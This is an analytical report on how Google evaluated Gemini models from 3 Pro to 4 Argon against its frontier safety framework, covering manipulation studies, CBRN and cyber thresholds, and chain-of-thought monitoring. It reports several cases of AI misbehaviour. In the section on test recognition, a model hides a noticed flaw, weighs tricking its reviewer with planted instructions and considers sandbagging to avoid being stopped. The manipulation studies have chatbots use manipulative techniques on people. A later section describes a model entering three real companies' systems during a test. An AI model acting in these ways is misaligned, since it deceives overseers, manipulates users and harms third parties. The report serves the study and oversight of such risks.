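Flynn and colleagues presented version 3.0 as addressing risks in proportion to their severity and reserving the strictest governance for critical threats. Like the CBRN and cyber CCLs, the new manipulation CCL depends on how much additional harm is expected compared with a world without generative AI.

Google applied this idea unevenly to Gemini 3 Pro. It tried to estimate harm for weapons and attackers' costs for cyberattacks. For manipulation, its experts chose the settings where they thought severe harm was most likely, but Google didn't publish an estimate of that harm. The CCLs for AI research don't mention expected harm.

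Google accepts the risk of a model that is below every CCL. For a model that reaches a misuse CCL, it introduces its criteria for adequate safeguards and security with "if, for example", so it could accept other grounds too. It can also accept less security than the framework recommends if similar models are no better protected, or if it judges that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks.

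The new approach lets Google concentrate its strictest reviews on abilities that people could use to cause mass harm. Flynn and colleagues also said that Google would continue to apply safeguards below the CCLs. Another strength is that Google compares each model with a world without generative AI. If it compared models only with those of its rivals, every company could keep adding a little risk without ever reaching a CCL.

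But the new approach also moves a judgement about risk to an earlier stage. Under version 2.0, Google mainly asked whether a model had a certain ability. If it did, Google had to write a safety case, in which it could consider how likely harm was. Under version 3.0, Google considers that likelihood when deciding whether the model has reached the CCL. If it estimates that the risk is low, it doesn't have to write a safety case, so this estimate, the most uncertain part of the assessment, may get less scrutiny than before.

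Another problem is that each domain has its own limit. Suppose Google counted 1,000 expected deaths a year as severe. A model that added 400 in each of three domains would reach no CCL, even though it would add 1,200 in total. The Tracked Capability Levels that Google introduced in April 2026 partly address this because they cover less extreme harm.

Google found that Gemini 3 Pro had met the cyber alert threshold but had not reached any CCL, so it judged the model acceptable for release. It wrote that the launch had gone through its "internal decision making processes" but did not name the body that approved it. For Deep Think, Google had named its Responsibility and Safety Council as the reviewer of the safety case.

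### The first manipulation study under the new CCL

Google distinguishes two kinds of harm from manipulation. Process harm is the damage to a person's autonomy when a model bypasses their reasoning, for instance by making them feel guilty. Outcome harm is the harm that results, such as a financial loss or damage to democracy. The framework focuses on outcomes, so Google based its verdict mainly on whether the model changed what people believed and did.

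Google recruited 610 people in the United Kingdom through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies. Of these, 421 discussed an assigned topic with a chatbot. Google had instructed the chatbot to persuade them of a particular position and had given it optional manipulative techniques. The other 189 read flashcards with common arguments for or against a position. Participants rated the direction and strength of their opinion on a numerical scale before and after the conversation or reading. Google also measured whether they were willing to sign a petition or donate to a relevant cause.

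On most measures, both Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro influenced people significantly more than the flashcards did. Google found no statistically significant difference between the two models and wrote that the results "did not near alert thresholds".

It reported the results as odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and the odds ratio here is the chatbot group's odds divided by the flashcard group's. thezvi cites ratios of 3.44 and 3.57 and objects that they could mean anything from almost universal success to almost none, because Google did not publish how often the flashcards worked. The following table shows what a ratio of 3.5 would mean at four hypothetical success rates for the flashcard group.

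| Influenced by flashcards | Influenced by the chatbot | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.4% | 2.4 |
| 5% | 15.6% | 10.6 |
| 20% | 46.7% | 26.7 |
| 50% | 77.8% | 27.8 |

thezvi's objection is correct. The harm from a manipulation campaign depends on how many more people it influences, and readers can't work this out from the odds ratio alone.

The study is also weak evidence that Gemini 3 Pro was no more manipulative than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google does not make clear whether 421 people talked to each model or were split between the two. If a model influences about half of the people it talks to, a study with 421 people per model has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 10 percentage points. With half as many people per model, the difference would have to be about 14 points to have the same chance of being detected. The study could easily have missed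 a smaller increase. thezvi also pointed out that Gemini 3 Pro did worse than its predecessor at getting people to act, and wondered whether it had refused to try. Google did not explain this result.

Google also examined how often the models used manipulative techniques, both in the study's conversations and in simulated ones where another chatbot played the user. Gemini 3 Pro used them more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro when Google told it to persuade, and also when Google told it only to help the user reach a decision, which is much closer to how people ordinarily use a chatbot. Google saw no evidence that the increase made the model more effective. It did not publish the frequencies.

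Outside testers sent the model about 75,000 prompts on topics such as extremism and threats to democracy. Their own classifier flagged a small share of the answers as overtly harmful. As thezvi noted, this did not test whether the model could change anyone's mind, the ability that mattered most for Google's verdict.

### The larger study of March 2026

Google DeepMind published a much fuller account four months later, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026). The paper describes the method in detail and reports nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. The studies covered public policy, finance and health. In the finance task, participants divided a hypothetical sum between a stable fund and a risky one. In the health task, they chose between two invented food supplements.

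The new design also addressed another of thezvi's complaints. In the 2025 study, Google had both told the chatbot to persuade people and offered it "dirty tricks", so nobody could tell how much the tricks contributed. Akbulut and colleagues compared two groups of chatbot users. They gave the model a hidden goal in both groups, but told it to use manipulative techniques in one and not to deceive people or invent misinformation in the other. A third group saw one-sided flashcards. The paper's appendices contain the counts behind the odds ratios, so thezvi's suspicion that Google wanted to hide such numbers now seems less plausible.

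The table shows the statistically significant differences. A belief "flips" when someone crosses the midpoint of a 100-point scale to the model's side.

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing belief strengthened | Both chatbots beat the flashcards | Both beat the flashcards, and the manipulative one did best | The non-manipulative chatbot did worse than the flashcards |
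| Belief flipped | Both beat the flashcards | Both beat the flashcards | The manipulative chatbot did best |
| Signed a petition or asked for advice | Both beat the flashcards | No difference | No difference |
| Gave up or risked bonus money | No difference | Both beat the flashcards | No difference |

In the public policy tests, an AI judge found manipulative techniques in 30.3 per cent of the model's responses when it was instructed to use them and in 8.8 per cent when it was not. The number of people it influenced did not differ significantly between the two cases, which supports Google's claim from November that more frequent manipulation was not more effective. The model had a hidden goal in both cases, however, so these rates don't measure how often Gemini 3 Pro manipulates someone who only wants help with a decision.

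Some techniques may even have been counterproductive. Appeals to fear or guilt correlated with less change in belief, while attacks on an out-group and attempts to make people doubt their surroundings correlated with more. These correlations may not be causal. For example, a model may resort to guilt because the other person is already resisting, and that resistance would explain the poor result.

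The study measured ordinary persuasion as well as manipulation, since participants may have changed their minds because they heard a good argument. Akbulut and colleagues therefore call their measure "persuasive efficacy". The non-manipulative chatbot's success in public policy suggests that ordinary argument or the conversation itself accounted for much of the effect there.

The larger study also shows how narrow the November evidence was. Petitions and donations were the measures for public policy, so the study of 610 people seems to have covered only that domain, and only in the United Kingdom. In the larger study, the model was most effective in finance, and results from India differed significantly from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. Akbulut and colleagues concluded that a result from one domain or country may not apply to another.

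Both studies used short text conversations. thezvi worried more about an assistant that comes to know someone very well by drafting their emails, managing their schedule and giving them advice. Google's verdict that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the manipulation CCL is plausible for the conversations it tested, but neither study provides much evidence about long relationships like this. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, cautioned that behaviour in the laboratory does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it. She wrote that Google would next study audio, video, images and AI agents, and was exploring how to ethically test influence over deeply held personal beliefs.

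### Signs that the model recognised tests

Google ran automated checks in every domain for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance in a test. For AI research and misalignment, staff also read transcripts. In some of these, Gemini 3 Pro correctly identified its environment as artificial. In a test that limited the length of its output, its reasoning included the line "This is likely a test of my ability to modify my own environment/constraints". Google found no sandbagging.

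In another test, the model identified that an email it had just sent was timestamped two hours in the future. It treated this as a possible flaw in the simulation and continued without mentioning it. Elsewhere, it considered whether its reviewer was a language model that it could trick with planted instructions.

In one transcript, the model considered something close to sandbagging. It had a secret goal, and the test would stop it if its outputs looked suspicious too often. To avoid being stopped, rather than to look incapable, it thought about doing only its ordinary tasks, which it described as sandbagging. It rejected the idea because its instructions made the secret goal important.

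A model that recognises a test may also score lower without meaning to deceive anyone. In one challenge, Gemini 3 Pro had a calculator that gave wrong answers. It considered fixing the calculator but reasoned that, in such environments, odd results may be deliberate and a later check may depend on them. Such reasoning about its situation could lead a model to leave the calculator alone and therefore fail a test of situational awareness.

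Google's checks are reassuring, but they can't rule out occasional sandbagging. If a model sandbagged in 1 per cent of its runs, a random sample of 100 transcripts would contain no sandbagging 37 per cent of the time, and Google did not publish how many transcripts it examined. For weapons and cyberattacks, Google reported only automated checks.

Widespread sandbagging on the hacking challenges is unlikely, since Gemini 3 Pro solved nearly all the hard ones. The low stealth scores are less reliable as evidence of safety. On one stealth challenge, Oversight Pattern, the model did much worse than the 2.5 models, and Google gave no reason. An ordinary failure is the more likely explanation, but a sandbagging model would be likely to hide this kind of ability.

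Google also searched the model's outputs from the later stages of training and found at least one case in which the model suspected it was being tested. In contradictory or impossible situations, the model sometimes expressed frustration and doubted that its surroundings were realistic. Google warned that a model aware of oversight during training may be more likely to sandbag. It called this search early work and plans to keep monitoring Gemini for such behaviour.

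### How readable the model's reasoning is

Google's search for sandbagging relied heavily on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. If this text became unreadable or misleading, Google would lose one of its best ways to detect bad intentions. Using two published metrics, Google found that 99.98 per cent of transcripts appeared comprehensible and 99.85 per cent appeared informative about the model's output. Both figures were at least as high as those for the previous generation.

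A widely used model could still produce many exceptions, since 0.15 per cent of a million transcripts is 1,500. thezvi raised a more basic objection, that reasoning can be readable without being faithful. A model could write a plausible explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer.

Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro's chain of thought accurately reflects its reasoning on tasks where reasoning is necessary, partly because of how it trained the model. It penalised long chains of thought but, with minor exceptions, did not reward or penalise their content. This is a sensible precaution, because penalising suspicious reasoning could train a model to hide it.

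That conclusion is more convincing for a complicated cyberattack, which a model could hardly plan without writing down intermediate steps, than for simple tasks. In Google's published example, Gemini 3 Pro works out how many of five animals (a dolphin, an eagle, a penguin, a tiger and a hawk) swim better than they fly. The model could probably have answered this without any written reasoning, so the example shows that the text is readable but not that the model depended on it.

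### What Google left out

Google published more about Gemini 3 Pro than about any earlier model at release, but the detail varied between domains.

| Domain | Version in the main tests | Published results | Alert threshold given as a number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Earlier version | Multiple-choice scores for the final version, expert findings in words | No |
| Cyberattacks | Final version | Number of challenges solved | No |
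| Manipulation | Final version | Odds ratios without the underlying rates | No |
| AI research | Final version | Score on each task, but no overall score | No |
| Misalignment | Earlier version | Number of challenges solved and normalised scores | No |

Testing an earlier version is hard to avoid when expert testing takes weeks and the developer keeps improving the model, and all the outside testers did so too. Google judged that the final version was not materially more capable, but it did not publish the general capability tests behind that judgement. Readers therefore have to trust that these tests would have revealed a change in a specific dangerous skill.

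Google has less reason to withhold the alert thresholds, because an attacker would learn nothing useful from the odds ratio that triggers a manipulation alert. Without that number, nobody outside Google can check the claim that the results were not near the threshold.

The outside testers' names did not seem to be secret. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported on the day of the launch that Google had named Apollo, Vaultis and Dreadnode, and TechRound added the UK's AISI. In December, Google DeepMind (2025) again named the three companies as testers of Gemini 3. But in the report, Google named only Panoplia Laboratories, which ran the laboratory trial with novices. It did not attribute the other outside findings to anyone, so a researcher who wants to know more about the strategic deception that testers found doesn't know whom to ask.

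Google DeepMind reported even less about Deep Think mode. The Gemini 2.5 version of this mode had set off the only CBRN alert. In the Gemini 3 Pro model card, Google DeepMind wrote in one sentence that framework tests using the new Deep Think mode had given results consistent with the original assessment. The card includes no scores for the mode, so readers can't tell how close it came to any threshold.

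A smaller inconsistency is that Google refers to five stealth tests in its threat model but four in its method and results, and doesn't explain the difference.

### How outside researchers judged the report

thezvi found the report "highly frustrating to read" because Google withheld important numbers or made them hard to find. He was much less critical of its main conclusion. He did not believe that Gemini 3 posed a frontier safety problem, agreed that it was not close to dangerous levels in AI research, and did not call its release a mistake. He also praised Google for treating manipulation as a top-level threat, which he said other major laboratories did not do.

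He disagreed most strongly about cybersecurity. He thought the model probably gave attackers substantial help and that Google was downplaying this. He noted that Google had responded to the model's near-perfect score on its old test by pointing to a harder test that it had not shown readers. The complaint is fair, although Google did outline the new test.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, ran its own tests. CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* reported that Gemini 3 Pro achieved state-of-the-art scores on text and vision but did much worse on safety, ranking ninth on a risk index on which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was the safest frontier model. thezvi quotes Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, who wrote that Gemini was worse than GPT, Claude and Grok on jailbreaks, help with bioweapons, overconfidence, deception and harmful actions as an agent.

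This ranking is consistent with Google's verdict on the CCLs, which concern what a model can do, not how often it refuses. But resistance to jailbreaks matters for the safeguards Google kept because of the cyber alert. In the model card, Google DeepMind listed vulnerability to jailbreaks as one of the model's main risks, though it said the model had improved on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google wrote that its cyber safeguards "substantially reduce the risk posed", but it published no figures on how often they withstood its red teams' attacks.

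## Short model cards and a test that reached real companies, 2026

Between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 4 Argon, Google released one stronger Pro model and several versions of Flash, its faster and cheaper line. It published its findings on these models mostly as short tables and paragraphs in model cards. During this period, Google also revised its framework, and Gemini 3.7 Flash set off the first CBRN alert since Deep Think. A Gemini model also entered the systems of three real companies during a contractor's test.

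### Gemini 3.1 Pro

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (February 2026) covers the framework in about the last three of its nine pages. Google ran its full set of tests, mostly in Deep Think mode, which it had given only one sentence for Gemini 3 Pro. It found that the model had reached no CCL and had met one alert threshold, the cyber one, which Gemini models had been meeting since 2.5 Pro.

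Google wrote that cyber capabilities had increased since Gemini 3 Pro but gave no scores. It also reported that Deep Think performed "considerably worse" than the ordinary mode once it took the cost of running Deep Think into account. Suppose the ordinary mode solves a challenge in 10 per cent of attempts, while Deep Think solves it in 40 per cent at ten times the price. For the price of one Deep Think attempt, an attacker could make ten ordinary ones, with a 65 per cent chance of at least one success, so the ordinary mode would be better value. Google also found no sign of higher capability when it let Deep Think use a great deal of computing.

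Google found that the model could give "highly accurate and actionable information" about weapons, but not instructions that were new or complete enough at the critical stages. This is a stronger description than Gemini 3 Pro received in November, when experts mostly found too little detail to act on. Google still placed the model below the CBRN alert threshold. The highest odds ratio for manipulation was 3.6, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro.

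The card is more informative about AI research. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 1.27 on RE-Bench, where 1 is the level of a good human-written solution. Google also gave Gemini 3 Pro's average, 1.04, which it had left out of the November report. The alert threshold must be above 1.27, but Google did not publish it. If Google still used five tasks, their scores rose by a total of 1.15, but it gave details of only one task, so readers can't tell whether the model improved on all five or mainly on one or two.

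The one task was to speed up a training script. The model cut the running time from 300 seconds to 47, while the human reference solution takes 94. Google described this as double the human-normalised baseline score, but seems to have meant double the speed. With the times in seconds, the formula for normalised scores gives (47 − 300) / (94 − 300), or about 1.23, rather than 2. With their logarithms, it gives about 1.6.

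The results on situational awareness may matter more. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded almost every time on three challenges that no earlier model had solved consistently. Google still placed it below the alert threshold because it was inconsistent on the other challenges, and its stealth was similar to Gemini 3 Pro's. Google's argument that its models can't do severe harm in secret requires them to lack either situational awareness or stealth. As situational awareness improves, the argument depends more on the small set of stealth tests.

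### Verdicts without scores

The blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, was glad that Google had run its tests and summarised them, but called it "rather unacceptable" to publish only a quick summary for a candidate frontier model. He overstated some points, writing that the model had reached several alert thresholds when Google listed only one, and that Google gave no details on AI research when the card includes the RE-Bench averages.

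He was right about cybersecurity, where the details mattered most. In November, Google had argued that Gemini 3 Pro was below the CCL because it completed none of 13 simulated attacks from start to finish. If the stronger 3.1 Pro completed two or three, Google would need a new argument. If it still completed none, Google could have said so briefly without helping an attacker.

For more on Gemini 3.1 Pro's evaluations and mitigations, Google referred readers to the Gemini 3 Pro report. That report explains the methods, but it can't contain results for a model released three months later. The 3.1 Pro card also refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for the training data, known limitations and risks. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Model Card* (2026) does the same for limitations and acceptable use. The Flash cards form a longer chain. To learn about the training data for Gemini 3.8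 Flash, a reader has to go from its card to those for 3.7, 3.6, 3.5 and finally 3 Flash. These references avoid repetition when little has changed, but they make it hard to see what Google checked again.

A separate dispute concerned an update to Deep Think, which Google released without safety results before the 3.1 Pro card was out. According to thezvi, Google said that the framework did not require new tests for the update, but that it had run some and would share the results soon. The updated mode turned out to run on Gemini 3.1 Pro, so its card contained the missing results.

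Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, thought the critics were missing the point, because a model's abilities depend on how much computing it uses per answer, and anyone can build software that makes an existing model use more. He proposed that companies test what a model could do with, for example, $1,000 of computing and good scaffolding, so that a mode like Deep Think would bring few surprises. thezvi replied that working out how to spend the money well is a large part of the difficulty, so a product that does this for the user makes a malicious person more capable in practice. Google's cost-adjusted cyber test is close to what Brown proposed, but without the budgets and scores, outsiders can't use it to settle the argument.

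### Version 3.1 and Tracked Capability Levels

Version 3.1 of the framework, from April 2026, is the only version so far without a press release, according to frontierrisk. Its main addition is the Tracked Capability Level (TCL), which marks a danger less severe than a CCL that Google still considers worth managing in itself. A TCL is easy to confuse with an alert threshold because both sit below a CCL, but an alert warns that a model may soon reach the CCL.

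| | Alert threshold | TCL | CCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it marks | A CCL may be near | Risk of significant harm | Risk of severe harm |
| Where it applies | Every CCL | CBRN; stealth and situational awareness | CBRN, cyber, manipulation, AI research |
| What Google does | Estimates the distance to the CCL and draws up a response plan | Assesses the risk left after mitigation | The same, supported by a safety case |
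| Recommended security | None | No fixed level | Level 2+, 3 or 4 |

A model reaches the CBRN TCL if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to create a material risk of attacks causing significant harm. The TCL for stealth and situational awareness replaced the lower of the two exploratory levels for misalignment. Version 3.1 has no replacement for the higher level, which covered models that might be dangerous even with their written reasoning monitored. Google DeepMind did not mention the removal of that level separately in the list of changes.

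Version 3.1 also explains how Google decides whether an updated model needs a full assessment. After each round of further training, staff compare the new version with the last one that had a full assessment, using general benchmarks and sometimes lighter versions of the dangerous capability tests. This baseline is sensible because if Google compared each version only with the one before it, many small improvements could add up to a large one without triggering a new assessment.

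Google DeepMind may skip the full assessment for low-risk external deployments, such as giving a model to a few trusted testers, if its governance function would accept the remaining risk even from a model at a TCL or CCL.

In frontierrisk's assessment, a staff member of GovAI, a research group on AI governance, praised the TCLs because Google's duties had previously depended mainly on the risk of severe harm. The reviewer considered the TCL for stealth and situational awareness arguably the most important one to get right, but found it vague, with no indication of which tests would determine whether a model had reached it. The reviewer also wanted firmer rules on outside experts, whom Google involves "as needed". Anthropic, by contrast, has said it will seek external review of its risk reports under certain conditions.

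### The Flash models

Until August, Google judged its Flash models by the results for its Pro models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* explains that Google used the results for Gemini 3 Pro, the more capable model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) and *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), the model cards from May and July, rely on the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Model | Card | Basis of the assessment | Cyber | CBRN | Overall verdict |
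|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 Flash | May | 3.1 Pro results, extra cyber tests | "Remains below the cyber CCL" | No separate finding | "Unlikely to reach any CCLs" |
| 3.6 Flash | July | 3.1 Pro results, extra cyber tests | "Remains below the cyber CCL" | No separate finding | "Unlikely to reach any CCLs" |
| 3.7 Flash | August | Full assessment under version 3.1 | Alert threshold reached, CCL not reached | Alert threshold reached, TCL and CCL not reached | No TCL or CCL reached |
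| 3.8 Flash | September | 3.7 Flash results | No separate finding | No separate finding | "Unlikely to reach any T/CCLs" |

Google did not say whether 3.5 and 3.6 Flash had themselves met the cyber alert threshold. It also did not say whether they had reached any TCLs, although version 3.1 was already in force.

Relying on 3.1 Pro was harder to justify for these two models than for a weaker one. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 63.9 per cent on MLE-Bench, a test of machine learning engineering, against 42.6 per cent for 3.1 Pro. On DeepSWE, which tests long software projects, it scored 49 per cent against 12 per cent. Google DeepMind acknowledged that the model excelled at coding and agentic work, but concluded that it had no "material increases in performance" in the framework's domains. One of those domains is automated AI research, much of which is engineering. The full assessment of 3.7 Flash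 later put it below the alert threshold for AI research, which suggests that the conclusion about 3.6 Flash was correct in that domain.

### The second CBRN alert

Gemini 3.7 Flash came out on 13 August, according to 9to5Google (2026). Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), reports that experts found a "modest capability uplift" over the web in CBRN tests. In both scenarios they tried, some experts got accurate and actionable information for every stage of an attack. Google therefore concluded that the model had reached the alert threshold. It ruled out "with reasonable confidence" that the model had reached the CCL, because the average red-teaming scores were modest and the experts had to steer the model explicitly to get certain details.

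The need for steering is a good reason, since the CCL concerns people with low to medium resources, who may not know what to ask. It is a weaker reason if a group has one trained member or gets the right questions from someone who knows them. The average score is less reassuring, because it can be low even if the model gives two experts out of ten a complete set of instructions and gives the other eight little.

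Google's verdict on the CBRN TCL is harder to understand. It ruled out the TCL because the model lacked the "actionable depth necessary to complete priority harm journeys". But in the next row of the table, it wrote that some experts had obtained actionable information across the full journey. A model close enough to the CCL to set off its alert would presumably also have passed a level meant for lesser harm. The two verdicts may rest on different scenarios or users, but Google did not explain this in the card. The case supports frontierrisk's complaint that nobody can tell "significant" from "severe" CBRN harm in practice.

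In July, Google had found no material increase in Gemini 3.6 Flash over 3.1 Pro, which was below the CBRN alert threshold. About a month later, 3.7 Flash was above it. 3.7 Flash may have improved suddenly, but its gains on two biology benchmarks were moderate, from 76.1 to 82.1 per cent on LABBench2 and from 80.6 to 87.1 per cent on the easier part of BioMysteryBench. The tests may also have changed, or 3.6 Flash may have been closer to the threshold than Google thought. Google reported no expert CBRN testing of 3.6 Flash that could show which explanation is right, though it did strengthen that model's CBRN and cyber safeguards.

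In the other domains, Google found 3.7 Flash better than 3.1 Pro at situational awareness and about as good at stealth. The model could recognise that it was in a test but "cannot successfully bypass testing restrictions". Google reported its cyber finding in a single sentence without scores. In an early copy of the card, Google DeepMind wrote that it would publish a fuller report "shortly", and it later replaced this with a link. As with Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, the fuller evidence came after the release, though this time the first card included the verdicts for each domain.

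### Gemini 3.8 Flash and the cyber models

Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash about three weeks after 3.7. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) relied on the 3.7 results and stated that the company was confident the new model was also unlikely to reach a TCL or CCL. It did not repeat that 3.7 Flash had met two alert thresholds, so someone who read only the newer card would not learn that experts had found cause for a warning about weapons.

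The card has no finding for Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, a variant that came out the same day. Google called it "our most capable cybersecurity model" in *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* and advertised its ability to find and repair software flaws. Its predecessor, 3.5 Flash Cyber, had done much better than the ordinary 3.5 and 3.6 Flash at finding serious flaws in complex programs such as Chrome and Safari. Google DeepMind (2026) ran that test without safety guardrails, on an evaluation that Google's Big Sleep team built.

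A model that finds flaws can help defenders repair them and attackers exploit them, so it is an obvious candidate for its own cyber verdict. Kevin Bankston worried in 2025 that Google might publish no separate results for versions it had fine-tuned for cybersecurity, and the 3.8 Flash card contains none. Restricting a specialised model to vetted defenders may make it safe to release, but doesn't show whether it is below the CCL.

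### The intrusion of May 2026

In May 2026, a Gemini model entered the computer systems of three companies during a test run by a contractor, Irregular. Google confirmed the incident in September, after a report in The Wall Street Journal. It didn't mention the intrusion in the model cards it published between those dates for Gemini 3.6 and 3.7 Flash, or in its September card for 3.8 Flash.

The intrusion is evidence that at least some of the skills Google measures work outside a simulation, because nobody designed the three companies' systems as exercises for a model. Benchmark scores don't provide this evidence, since the designers of capture-the-flag challenges plant the flaws and plan a solution.

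It is much weaker evidence about the cyber CCL, because getting into a network is only an early phase of the high-impact attacks the CCL covers. The number of companies is also hard to interpret without knowing how many the model could have reached, since three out of three would be alarming but three out of ten thousand would mainly show that some companies have poor security.

An intrusion alone doesn't show what the model was trying to do. A test can have an unintended route to the internet, and a model that mistakes a real server for part of the exercise is following its instructions, so the failure would mainly be that of the people who set up the test. If a model recognises the boundary of a test and goes around it, the incident is evidence about loss of human control and would count against Google's claims about what its models can't do.

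In either case, the incident exposes a weakness in how version 3.1 treats small deployments. Google DeepMind defines low-risk external deployments as small, private releases to particular outside groups, and a contractor's test seems to fit that definition. Limiting who can use a model reduces the risk of misuse but does little to protect third parties if the model can act on systems outside the test.

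Google did not break any promise in its framework by staying silent. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 mention informing governments only about models that have reached a CCL, and Google said no Gemini model had. Some delay can also be justified, because details published too early could help others exploit the same weaknesses. But Google could have described the incident without naming the companies or explaining how the model got in. Other laboratories that use contractors for such tests could then have checked their own arrangements months earlier.

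### What the law now requires

Companies began publishing frontier safety policies voluntarily in September 2023, and twelve had done so by December 2025, according to METR. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, they must also publish a transparency report, which can be part of a model card. The report must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part.

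The law requires only summaries, so a card as short as Gemini 3.1 Pro's could satisfy much of it. It is less clear whether that card would satisfy the part about outside evaluators, since Google mentioned none in it.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, asks for more detailed reporting but requires less of it to be public. Signatories send the EU's AI Office a full safety report on each covered model, and publish a summary only if this is needed to assess or reduce the risks. An example framework by METR (2025), which links to the code's safety chapter, has headings for what these reports contain, how they are updated, the resources for evaluations and the role of independent assessors. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote separate documents to meet the two sets of rules. Google appears to rely on its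 existing framework, a choice that frontierrisk tentatively welcomed.

Both sets of rules also cover incident reporting, but the reports go to the authorities, not the public. California's definition of a critical safety incident mainly covers death, injury, catastrophic harm and models that deceive their developers, so a model getting into three companies' systems would not automatically count.

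## Gemini 4: thresholds Google could no longer rule out

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026 and gave it first to trusted cyber defenders. On 13 October, it released the model more widely and published a 217-page safety report, more than eight times as long as the one for Gemini 3 Pro. Google wrote in the report that it could no longer rule out that Argon, without safeguards, was approaching two CCLs and one TCL (a lower level for less severe harm).

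| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 September | Google announces Argon and gives selected defenders access |
| 13 October | Wider release of Argon, with model card and safety report |
| 28 October | Google announces Gemini 4 Carbon, again for selected defenders first |
| Mid-November | Google releases Gemini 4 Neon, which replaces Argon |

In October, Google released Argon through its programming interface and to subscribers to its $100-a-month plan, according to Willison (2026), a software developer who maintains a tool for using Gemini models. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described Google's approach to the model's safety on the same day. Users of Gemini 2.5 Pro had waited 34 days for any dangerous capability results. Only early testers had Argon before its results were public, and only for thirteen days.

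### What Google meant by "approaching"

In the executive summary, which thezvi quotes at length, Google reported "a significant step up in capability" over earlier Gemini models in the framework's domains. It wrote that it "cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching several significant capability thresholds", and named three:

- The Cyber Uplift Level 1 CCL, for significant help to people pursuing high-impact cyberattacks.
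- The CBRN Uplift Level 1 CCL, but only for biological information.
- The TCL for stealth and situational awareness, for the potential to undermine or evade human oversight.

Readers can easily mistake "approaching" for "reaching". For example, thezvi summarised the finding as capabilities "potentially crossing key thresholds", a stronger claim than the one he quotes.

Taken literally, Google's sentence would add little new information about cyberattacks, because Gemini models had been meeting the cyber alert threshold, which indicates that a model may be approaching a CCL, since 2.5 Pro. Google may instead have meant the framework's status "cannot rule out being at the CCL", which it had used for Deep Think in 2025. The new mitigations it mentioned fit that reading but don't prove it, since Google also adds mitigations after an ordinary alert. The report's table of thresholds was unclear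 to thezvi, who called its layout "very sloppy and confusing" and offered his own interpretation.

The difference matters because Google's framework can require much more of the company when a model may have reached a CCL than when it is only approaching one. Google could have removed the ambiguity by giving each CCL one of the statuses defined in the framework.

### Cyberattacks

Google had placed Gemini 3 Pro below the cyber CCL partly because it completed none of 13 simulated attacks. Google was less sure that Argon fell below it, perhaps because of the security work it publicly claims the model has done.

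Google says Argon can find, confirm and repair critical software flaws without human help, according to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026). Wiz, Google's cloud security business, used the model to scan critical public infrastructure. Google says Argon found a flaw that exposed sensitive personal information in software used by hospitals worldwide, and that earlier frontier models had missed it. Google did not name the software or say whether anyone had repaired the flaw.

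Wiz also tested the model on live web systems without giving it their source code. Help Net Security reports that Argon did better than Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, Google's specialised security model, at mapping the parts of a system open to attack, finding flaws and producing evidence that someone could exploit them.

These skills belong to expensive parts of an attack. Rodriguez and colleagues estimate that reconnaissance and weaponisation together make up 55 per cent of the average cost. But an attacker would still have to turn evidence that a flaw is exploitable into a working weapon, and get through the other phases without being caught.

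Argon tied for first place on CWE-bench with 68 per cent, but that benchmark tests whether a model can repair flaws, so the score is less informative about attacks. None of these results comes from the framework's tests. They show that Argon is good at security work, which makes Google's doubt about the CCL plausible, but not how far the model is from enabling severe harm.

### Biological information

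For weapons, Google could not rule out "informational uplift with severe harm potential" in biology. It did not say the same of chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons.

The word "informational" matters because good information doesn't necessarily lead to success in a laboratory, as the 2025 trial with novices suggested. But the models in that trial were more than a year older than Argon, and a trained person may benefit more from accurate information than a novice does.

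The alert for Gemini 3.7 Flash came seven weeks before Google announced Argon, whereas the 2025 CBRN alert for Deep Think gave no advance warning. Google ruled out the CCL for 3.7 Flash but not for Argon, the stronger model. The 3.7 Flash alert therefore worked as an early warning, although seven weeks is a short time to prepare safeguards.

Google assessed Argon separately against the CBRN CCL and the CBRN TCL, but its summary mentions only the CCL. A model that may be close to causing severe harm has presumably already reached the level for lesser harm, so Google may have left out the TCL as redundant. The verdicts on 3.7 Flash were similarly hard to reconcile.

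### Stealth and the monitoring of reasoning

Until Argon, Google had mainly argued that its models could not do severe harm in secret because they lacked situational awareness, stealth or both. If Argon may be approaching the level at which these abilities together threaten human control, that argument is no longer enough, and Google has to rely more on how the model tends to behave and on whether people would catch it if it misbehaved.

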